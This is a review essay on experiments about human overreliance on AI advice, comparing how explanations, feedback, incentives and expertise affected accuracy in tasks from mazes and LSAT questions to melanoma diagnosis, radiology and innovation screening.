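Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations did little to reduce overreliance in easy mazes, which people could solve about as quickly as they could check an explanation. They reduced it in hard mazes, where checking a marked route took much less effort than finding one, but they helped less when they were harder to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them a larger bonus. The last study measured how much people valued different kinds of explanation by offering them trade-offs between pay and effort.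 Its results were also consistent with the theory that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right.

This is the controlled test that Fok and Weld's sorting of earlier studies lacked. But mazes are an unusually favourable case, because everything a person needs to check the AI's answer is on the screen.

The bonus result also suggests that laboratory studies that pay participants nothing extra for catching errors may overstate how much people would over-rely on AI at work, since those participants have little reason to look for errors. But real jobs have their own pressures, such as a long queue of cases, and no online experiment has stakes like a wrongly refused mortgage.

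### Pooled results and the role of feedback

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Pairs tended to do better than the better partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the AI. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence led pairs to beat the better partner.

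This doesn't mean that explanations do harm, because a pair can fall short of the AI alone with or without them, and they might still narrow the gap. Another meta-analysis, cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured more directly what explanations add to a prediction. It found that AI assistance improved people's performance and that explanations gave no further improvement.

A newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), shows no sign that the overall shortfall is disappearing. AI agents found and screened the studies, extracted the results and combined them, with very little human involvement. Pairs again did worse than the better partner alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the gap may not have grown. Growth would not be surprising, though, because AI systems are improving and Vaccaro and colleagues found losses where the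 AI was the stronger partner.

These averages may be too pessimistic because of how researchers run their experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice, and participants never found out whether they had been right. Only 10 papers included a condition that gave participants feedback on outcomes. Without that feedback, people can't learn, for example, that the AI tends to be wrong whenever its explanation relies on a particular feature.

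Feedback seemed to matter a great deal when people also had explanations:

| | Results pooled | Pair compared with the better partner (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. A loan officer who sees which borrowers repay is closer to the second row than the first. The positive estimate rests on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each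 of the other study features in Vaccaro's analysis.

Hullman and colleagues make a more basic criticism, that in some of these experiments even an ideal reasoner could not have worked out the right answer from what the participants saw. Where that is true, accepting wrong advice isn't evidence of a human bias.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Most of the pooled experiments used highlighted words, heatmaps or lists of features. Language models now write their reasons in prose, which could be easier to check or just more persuasive. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on this question, and the answer varied by task.

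In one study, 27 people solved up to 16 visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with a missing panel, which participants chose from eight options. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise it again. One block of puzzles came with written explanations from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other came with heatmaps from DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles. To make a heatmap, the researchers blanked out one small square of the image at a time and recorded how much the network's score for its answer changed.

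| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Cohen and colleagues also looked separately at puzzles where the participant had initially disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, the share fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a change well within chance. There was therefore no sign that explanations were especially useful when the AI was wrong.

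The rise in confidence was statistically significant but small, and the explanation may not have caused it. Nobody did a third round without an explanation, so people might have grown more confident just from looking at the puzzle again. The design could also hide a benefit of explanations, because participants had already committed to an answer twice before they saw one.

In a second study, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 people into five groups of 20. One group solved ten puzzles alone. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each of the eight options. The researchers picked puzzles so that every group with AI help received six right answers and four wrong ones. People working alone got 24.6% right, and the groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among those four groups.

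People who saw written explanations rejected wrong advice and found the right answer in 13 of 80 opportunities (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for people who saw probabilities. The test across all four groups gave *p* = .055, just short of the usual threshold for significance. With only 20 people per group and four pieces of wrong advice per person, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but the observed difference could also be due to chance.

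Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the answers came from Claude in the written-explanation group and from DCNet in the probability group. The two systems made different mistakes, and the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group. People might have recovered more often from DCNet's errors because those errors were easier to spot.

The written explanations worked much better on the LSAT. In this study, 80 people in four groups of 20 answered ten questions with help from OpenAI's GPT-5, which again gave six right answers and four wrong ones. One group saw short explanations by human experts, taken from Bansal's experiment.

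| Shown with the AI's answer | Right advice accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Participants who saw the language model's explanations accepted right advice more often and recovered from wrong advice more often. They were the only group to beat the 60% that the AI would have scored alone, and they were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups. The evidence on recovery is less secure, because Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error. Participants still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

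One reason for the success may be that the researchers prompted the model to write a sentence or two about every answer option, including the ones it rejected. Readers could compare the case for each option instead of seeing only a defence of the model's answer, and might find the correct argument under an option the model had rejected.

The type of task could also matter. An earlier version of the paper suggested that people have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes, which uses up working memory, whereas an LSAT question is already in words. The three studies don't isolate the effect of task type, since the models and prompts also differed between tasks.

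That earlier version drew a stronger conclusion from the same experiments. It described a "persuasion paradox", in which narrative explanations increase people's confidence and reliance without improving their performance, and sometimes worsen it. The current version says that no single kind of support works everywhere and notes that the recovery differences in the visual puzzles were not significant. This is the better reading, because the LSAT results contradict a general paradox and the puzzle results are too uncertain to show that explanations made anyone perform worse.

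### How the AI's error rate affects the result

Cohen and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 60% so that participants would meet enough errors to study. A more accurate AI could turn the LSAT success into a failure even if people behaved in exactly the same way. Suppose they reject a share *x* of right advice and recover from a share *y* of wrong advice. The pair then beats the AI alone only while the AI's accuracy is below

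*y* / (*x* + *y*).

On the LSAT, this threshold is 42% for people who saw only the AI's answer. Expert explanations raise it to 53%, and language-model explanations raise it to 81%. That is a big improvement, but current models probably get more than 81% of ordinary LSAT questions right. If an AI were right 95% of the time and people kept the same habits, the best group would score about 87%, 8 points below the AI alone.

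People might defer more to an AI they knew was more accurate. They would then reject correct advice less often, but they would probably also catch fewer errors. Experiments that hold the AI's error rate constant can't show how people would handle this trade-off. It is also much easier to stay alert for errors that occur in four cases out of ten than in one out of fifty.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the visual-puzzle group that saw probabilities would have been if the AI had decided some cases by itself. They substituted the AI's answer whenever its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. Nobody worked under this rule, so the result is only a benchmark, but it suggests that people overrode the AI in many cases where its probabilities gave them good reason to accept its answer.

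Other LSAT experiments are less encouraging about written explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes one in which a language model's responses improved people's accuracy by 10%. But when right and wrong responses were equally common, people with the model's help were 4% less accurate than the model alone.

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning traces in a much larger experiment, in which 559 people solved ten LSAT-style problems. Participants saw the AI's answer alone, a full reasoning trace followed by the answer, or the answer with a summary of the trace. They performed about as well with the summaries as with the answer alone. This might differ from Cohen's result because a summary of how a model reached its answer need not evaluate every alternative. Cohen's result, which came from groups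 of 20, might also have been partly luck.

### More agreement about used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested written explanations on a task closer to an everyday decision. Its 240 participants looked at German used-car listings, with photographs and specifications, and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. They had bought or evaluated used cars before but were not dealers. Three independent car experts determined the correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 provided the advice, and the researchers chose the listings so that this advice was right 75% of the time.

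Explanations significantly raised acceptance of right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the rate at which people overrode wrong advice barely changed. The two effects did not differ significantly (*p* = .40), so the results do not establish a selective benefit. Each person saw only four wrong recommendations, drawn from a pool of 16, so the experiment could have missed a modest rise or fall in the override rate.

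Accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%, depending on what the group saw, whereas accepting all of the AI's advice would have given 75%. Out of every 100 decisions, participants rejected correct advice about 21 times and wrong advice about 10 times, so their overrides were about twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one.

The researchers suggest that the explanations described how the system had reached its advice but gave no further evidence about the car. This fits the verification argument. A buyer who reads that the mileage is low for the price could already see the mileage on the screen, and still needs to know what such cars normally sell for. The pay may also have affected the result, because participants received a fixed £2.50 however well they judged the cars and so earned nothing extra for checking.

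A small net effect could also be the sum of two larger, opposing effects. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice with and without feature-based explanations in a price-classification experiment with 200 people. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. But they also tended to trust the system's competence more and to feel more strongly that it was responsible for the outcome, both of which were associated with accepting more wrong advice.

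The shift in responsibility adds to the usual account based on trust. People might consider an AI only moderately reliable and still check it less carefully because the decision no longer feels like their own. But Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations and measured transparency, trust and responsibility without varying each separately, so some other difference between people could produce the links among the three.

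### Longer explanations and greater confidence

People seem to treat an explanation's length as a sign of quality. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The questions covered academic subjects and trivia, and most participants lacked the knowledge to answer them reliably.

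The models often had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations didn't convey. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence would be higher for the right one about 75% of the time on the academic questions and 78% on the trivia. People who read the model's ordinary explanations would be more confident in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the academic questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

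In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest responses had about nine words and gave no reasons, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident with short explanations than with no reasons, and more confident still with long ones. But the longer text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on the same pairwise measure was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, and the analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference.

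People did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were noticeably better at estimating whether the model was right. But their own answers to the academic questions were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which answer is right. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

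The models in these experiments were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder for lay readers to notice. The tendency to trust longer text comes from the readers, so it could well persist, but these experiments don't show how strong it is with current systems.

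Explanations can also help people judge themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews work by von Zahn and colleagues in which people made better decisions about what to delegate to an AI when explanations made clear how the model's reasoning differed from their own. People can learn something from such a difference that they wouldn't learn from a longer defence of the AI's answer.

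### Which features of an explanation people trust

An explanation might contain useful signs of whether the answer is right that readers overlook. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation. They then discussed the suggestions and gave a final answer.

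In one question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They correctly answered nitrogen. One AI used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence and explained its answer clearly. Anyone who knows the atomic numbers, 5 and 9, can check the arithmetic in seconds, so the explanations were more useful here than the confidence scores, which were higher for the wrong answer.

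The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the players' initial answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI. Even someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have scored only 77.6%. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion in just 1.7% of the cases where that could have happened.

The tournaments differed from most laboratory studies in ways that could explain this. The players were skilled, cared about winning, and could talk to each other. They also saw over several rounds which AIs tended to be right. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the correct one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. This fits Berger's argument about feedback, but every team had both feedback and explanations, so the tournaments can't show how much each contributed.

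Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation, such as its length and whether it quoted the question. They then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the players chose that AI's answer. The best predictors of these two outcomes were very different. For correctness, they included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The players' choices were easier to predict from surface features, such as the presence of quotations (70%) and overlap in wording (63%).

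The only feature in the top six on both lists was whether the explanation grounded its answer in evidence. Players also abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. Players can check a cited clue against the question, so the verification argument would predict that trust and accuracy line up here. But a quotation can also appear in an explanation without supporting the answer, and players seem to have given some credit to quotations in general.

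These are correlations, and easier questions may have led to both better explanations and more right answers. A language model graded qualities such as coherence, and its grades may reflect things that players couldn't assess during a game. The explanations may also have mattered less than this analysis suggests. One of the researchers coded recordings of the discussions and found that when teams revised an answer, they cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0% and an explanation in only 4.4%.

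But an explanation sometimes determined the team's answer. On one question, one AI agreed with the players' answer and reported 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer and reported 80% confidence. One player trusted the second AI's citation more because it came from the text of the question. The team switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct.

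## Experiments on medical diagnosis and innovation screening

In an early test, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed hospital clinicians AI predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, which made the clinicians less accurate. Explaining the predictions with heatmaps on the patients' chest X-rays did not significantly reduce the harm, even though doctors seem to know enough medicine to notice a bad explanation.

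Later experiments have mostly used language models, and their results conflict. Written explanations seem to have helped radiologists, but they made lay people and medical students more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Primary care physicians may have done slightly better without explanations.

### Lay people judging moles

The largest of these experiments is reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each one showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. They had advice from an image model, and the researchers chose the photographs so that each person got right advice on ten and wrong advice on two.

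One group saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. The other groups got a heatmap, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. The table shows by how many percentage points people's accuracy changed once they had the AI's help.

| Type of help | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
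| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The main figures did not change, judging by the ones in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

Written explanations produced both the largest gain from right advice and the largest loss from wrong advice. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 23.2 points with the bare prediction and 34.5 points with written explanations, a statistically significant difference (*p* = .032). But neither the extra gain from right advice (*p* = .18) nor the extra loss from wrong advice (*p* = .11) was significant by itself. So there is fairly good evidence that written explanations made people follow the AI more closely, but the size of the harm is much less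 certain.

Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, explanations raise average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The image model's accuracy was well above that, so explanations helped overall even though they made its mistakes more harmful.

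The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the image model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain that diagnosis by listing only criteria it was certain of and saying nothing else. This left it little room to express doubt, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. The experiment therefore tested how persuasive a language model is when it has to defend an answer it was given. An explanation that mentioned the evidence against the diagnosis might have done less damage.

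One of the errors shows why people found these explanations convincing. Before the experiment, participants learned a standard checklist for melanoma, which includes asymmetry and an irregular border. The image model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person could see from the photograph that this was roughly true, but couldn't judge whether that much asymmetry meant cancer, since harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

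Lay people were also poor judges of explanation quality. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, low-rated written explanations still improved accuracy by about 9 points more than low-rated sets of similar photographs, and by 11 or 12 points more than low-rated heatmaps. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News report on the study, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

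Across all types of help, the AI raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points but on melanomas by only 0.5, which could easily be chance. People raised fewer false alarms but showed no clear improvement at spotting cancer. Avoiding a needless appointment is a benefit, but it matters less than catching a melanoma. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this because it counts both errors equally.

### Physicians with the same kinds of help

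Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. The physicians saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three ranked diagnoses for each. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's advice was right about 79% of the time and raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

The physicians improved most with the bare prediction, by an average of 25.8 points, and least with written explanations, by 17.7. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction, which is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, so written explanations might have been much worse than the bare prediction or slightly better.

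Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. They suggest that doctors check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas lay people use it to form an opinion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes expertise as a "firewall".

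This is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall. If they would have got about 11 in 100 of these cases right by themselves, copying every wrong answer could lower their accuracy by at most 11 points. The lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. Comparing a 21-point drop with almost no drop exaggerates the difference between the groups.

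The physicians also passed up a lot of good advice. Copying the AI would have made their first diagnosis right about 80% of the time, but it was right only about 33% of the time. Their accuracy across all three diagnoses rose to about 60%, so many of them probably listed the AI's answer second or third. People this reluctant to adopt advice will also resist a lot of wrong advice, even if they can't tell which advice is wrong.

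Xu and colleagues also compared the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. They called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and the deferential share was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. Knowing more about skin disease made a similar difference, which suggests that knowledge of the specific subject matters as well as general medical training.

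This measure does not separate deference from ignorance. In the yes-or-no mole task, anyone who answered wrongly when the AI did had necessarily agreed with it. In the physicians' task, a student could reject the AI's wrong diagnosis, enter a different wrong one and still count as deferential. Students probably made more of these mistakes because they knew less. The same problem affects the finding that deferential physicians were less accurate before they saw any advice.

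Written explanations clearly helped the physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI, a significant difference. This could help a doctor decide when to refer a patient to a specialist, even if it doesn't improve the diagnosis.

Explanations may also help specialists improve their diagnoses. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* describes an experiment with 76 dermatologists, whose accuracy was 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations. The gain was significant, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a related study, found that explanations also raised dermatologists' trust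 in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses.

### Seeing the advice before making a judgment

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half made their own diagnosis first, then saw the advice and could revise. The other half saw the advice together with the photograph, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Everyone decided twice, so neither group had more chances to think.

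A person who sees the advice first might anchor on it, meaning they start from the AI's answer and adjust too little. The results are consistent with this. When the advice came first, the share of people who were deferential was about 8 percentage points higher on average among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians with written explanations. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians became "noticeably more likely to defer" when they saw the advice first.

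But none of these differences was significant once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The adjusted difference was 12 points (*p* = .15) for physicians with written explanations and close to zero for physicians with only the prediction. The differences in final accuracy between the two orders were also well within chance. Lay people who judged first were 0.5 points more accurate than those who saw the advice first, and physicians who judged first were 2 points less accurate.

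The experiment suggests that having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's reduces accuracy only a little, which is a decent argument for the practice if clinicians have the extra time. Xu and colleagues call the result clear evidence for it, which seems too strong. Other research favors showing the advice first. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite work on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. Early advice can anchor a doctor on a wrong answer, but it can also bring up a disease she would not have thought of.

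### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues' own experiment, published in 2026, produced the results most favourable to explanations. In it, 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. They typed their diagnoses as free text. The cases came from a diagnostic quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

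The radiologists worked in four groups, one of which had no AI help. The other three saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4. One group got a standard answer, one got a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of five possible diseases with a comment on each), and one got a step-by-step explanation leading to a single diagnosis.

| Type of advice | Radiologists in group | AI's diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
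|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points |
| List of five diagnoses | 30 | 65% (top choice) | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points |

Only the step-by-step group was significantly more accurate than the group without AI. It also beat the standard-answer group by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors.

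But the step-by-step advice was also right more often, in 80% of the 20 cases rather than 75%, a difference of one case. If the radiologists accepted that extra right answer 90% of the time, it could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways of separating the effect of the format from the effect of the advice's accuracy. When they controlled statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step format still had a significant advantage over the standard answer (*p* = .016). They also looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in all three formats. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the standard answer, and the step-by-step format had no significant effect. The second check is easier to interpret but leaves out many of the cases where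 advice could make a difference.

Other adjustments also made the result less certain. After accounting for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over the standard answer was still 7.0 points but no longer significant (*p* = .081). Controlling for decision time and for the length of the advice and answers reduced the advantage to 2.5 points. This adjustment may go too far, because a step-by-step explanation has to be longer and takes time to read. Still, the step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words and the standard answers 63, so radiologists may have been responding partly to length.

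Many of the standard answers included a brief reason or restated the facts of the case. Because the experiment compared a full argument with a short answer that sometimes included a reason, it provides little evidence about whether giving an explanation is better than giving none.

The radiologists' responses to wrong advice are the biggest problem for the paper's conclusion. They followed wrong step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time, and wrong standard answers 25.0% of the time when the accompanying explanation was correct and 30.6% when it was not. So there is no sign that step-by-step reasoning helped them catch more errors than the standard answer did. Its advantage seems to come from giving correct advice more often, and perhaps from radiologists being more willing to accept correct advice.

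The radiologists don't seem to have relied much on the quality of the AI's reasoning. With step-by-step advice, they accepted the AI's correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the explanation was also correct and 94.0% of the time when it contained errors. These figures come from different cases, so they don't show that bad explanations are more persuasive. But if the radiologists had judged the AI mainly by its reasoning, they should have accepted its diagnoses less often when the explanation contained errors.

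Step-by-step explanations did much better than the list of five diagnoses. When the top choice on the list was wrong, the radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of others.

This seems to contradict Cohen's law-school experiment, in which explanations covering every option worked well. The results may differ because a law-school question always includes the right option. The list of five diagnoses omitted the right disease in four of the 20 cases, so even a radiologist who compared them carefully could choose the wrong one.

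### Medical students paid for accuracy

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations help people separate good advice from bad. They had 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital each work through 15 real clinical cases. The students gave a probability for each possible diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-4, and then revised their probabilities. A scoring rule paid them more when their probabilities were closer to the truth, which gave them reason to take the task seriously and report their real beliefs.

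The AI's advice was right 73.4% of the time. Some students saw a single diagnosis and others saw probabilities, and some in each group also saw an explanation. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 when the advice was wrong. They helped on average because the advice was usually right. Khanna and colleagues report a net gain of 3.2 points, but this seems to leave out the losses. The gain from right advice alone is 0.734 × 4.3, or 3.2 points, and subtracting the loss from wrong advice leaves about 1.9.

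The students gave explained advice too much weight. Khanna and colleagues inferred from the revised probabilities how reliable the students thought the AI was. The students responded to right advice as if the AI were 88.2% accurate, and to wrong advice as if it were 79.2% accurate. They were somewhat more sceptical of wrong advice, but not nearly sceptical enough.

AI advice with explanations had its largest effects on students who were unsure of the diagnosis. It raised their accuracy by 13.8 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.4 when it was wrong, while confident students' accuracy barely changed. Khanna and colleagues emphasise that unsure students are the most vulnerable to wrong advice. But at the AI's actual accuracy, these figures work out to an average gain of about 6 points, so unsure students also benefited the most overall.

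The students underestimated by 23% how persuasive explained advice would be, and they overestimated how well they would judge the AI's reasoning.

Explanations between people can work better than explanations from AI. Khanna and colleagues discuss an experiment by Graeber, Roth and Schesch in which people gave each other financial advice. Explanations helped accurate information spread more than inaccurate information. People gave richer explanations when they were right, so listeners could use richness as a clue. Listeners don't have that clue when a language model explains a wrong diagnosis in as much detail as a right one.

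### Screening ideas for funding

The same tendency to agree appeared outside medicine, in an experiment where there was often no clear right answer. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 entries to a global health competition, making 3,002 decisions about which ideas should go forward. One group worked alone, another saw GPT-4's recommendations, and a third saw both the recommendations and GPT-4's written reasons for them.

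Screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. Written reasons increased agreement, particularly when they were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than the people working alone, but the group that saw reasons did no better than the group that saw only recommendations.

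AI help made screeners stricter. *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that people with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. All else equal, a stricter screener advances fewer weak ideas but also rejects more good ones. Lane and colleagues tentatively report some evidence that written reasons led people to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

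Rejecting a good idea can have much worse consequences than advancing a weak one. Later judges can still turn down the weak idea, but the good one may never get another look, and the organisation probably won't find out what it missed. Screening decisions could therefore improve on average while getting worse for the few ideas that matter most.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute also reports that written reasons were especially influential on subjective criteria, such as the quality of an idea. These criteria are the hardest to check. A screener can use the entry to check whether the team has tested its product, but not whether the idea is exciting, so a well-written reason may influence the screener more than it should.

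### Why the results differ

To make the medical experiments easier to compare, the table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between people who saw the AI's advice with written explanations and people who saw it without them. For the radiologists, it compares step-by-step explanations with the standard answer.

| Study | People | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
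| Xu and colleagues | Lay people | +4.8 | −6.5 | +2.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | Primary care physicians | −10.0 | +2.8 | −8.1 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | +4.3 | −4.6 | +1.9 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | not given | not given | +7.2 |

None of the differences for lay people or primary care physicians was significant on its own, so the table shows a pattern that needs explaining, but its figures are not firm estimates.

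The evidence that expertise protects people from bad explanations is mixed. Lay people and students followed explained advice more closely whether it was right or wrong, while physicians, if anything, followed it less. But the radiologists, the most experienced group, still followed most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of GPT-4's lists, and explanations didn't protect Jabbour's clinicians, who were also professionals. Expertise probably helps when a person knows enough about the particular case to have their own view, as Khanna's confident students did, and a medical degree doesn't guarantee that knowledge. The primary care physicians were nearly always wrong without help, so their resistance to the AI may have been general caution more than an ability to spot its mistakes.

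The advice was easier for some participants to check than for others. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows masses in the liver can look for them, and knows what they would mean. A lay person can see an irregular border but doesn't know how much irregularity is cause for concern. The primary care physicians had the relevant training but only a photograph, without the medical history or physical examination they would normally use to test a diagnosis. These differences fit the verification argument fairly well. But the radiologists caught no more errors with step-by-step reasoning than with the standard answer, so making a few findings easy to check may not be enough to expose a wrong diagnosis.

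The AI was right between 73% and 83% of the time in most of these comparisons, which is high enough that agreeing with it more often would raise average accuracy. If Xu's lay people responded to advice in the same way but the AI were right 95% of the time, written explanations would raise their accuracy by about 4 points compared with the bare prediction. If the AI were right half the time, explanations would lower it by about 1 point. The models in these experiments were GPT-4, GPT-4V and specialised image models, all well behind current systems.

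**Workload and incentives.** None of these experiments approached the workload of a normal day. Participants in the medical experiments judged 12 to 20 cases each, and Lane's screeners averaged about 13 decisions each. The radiologists had no time limit, unlike a doctor with patients waiting. Better incentives might help, as they did in the maze experiments, but wrong explanations misled Khanna's students even though they earned more for better answers.

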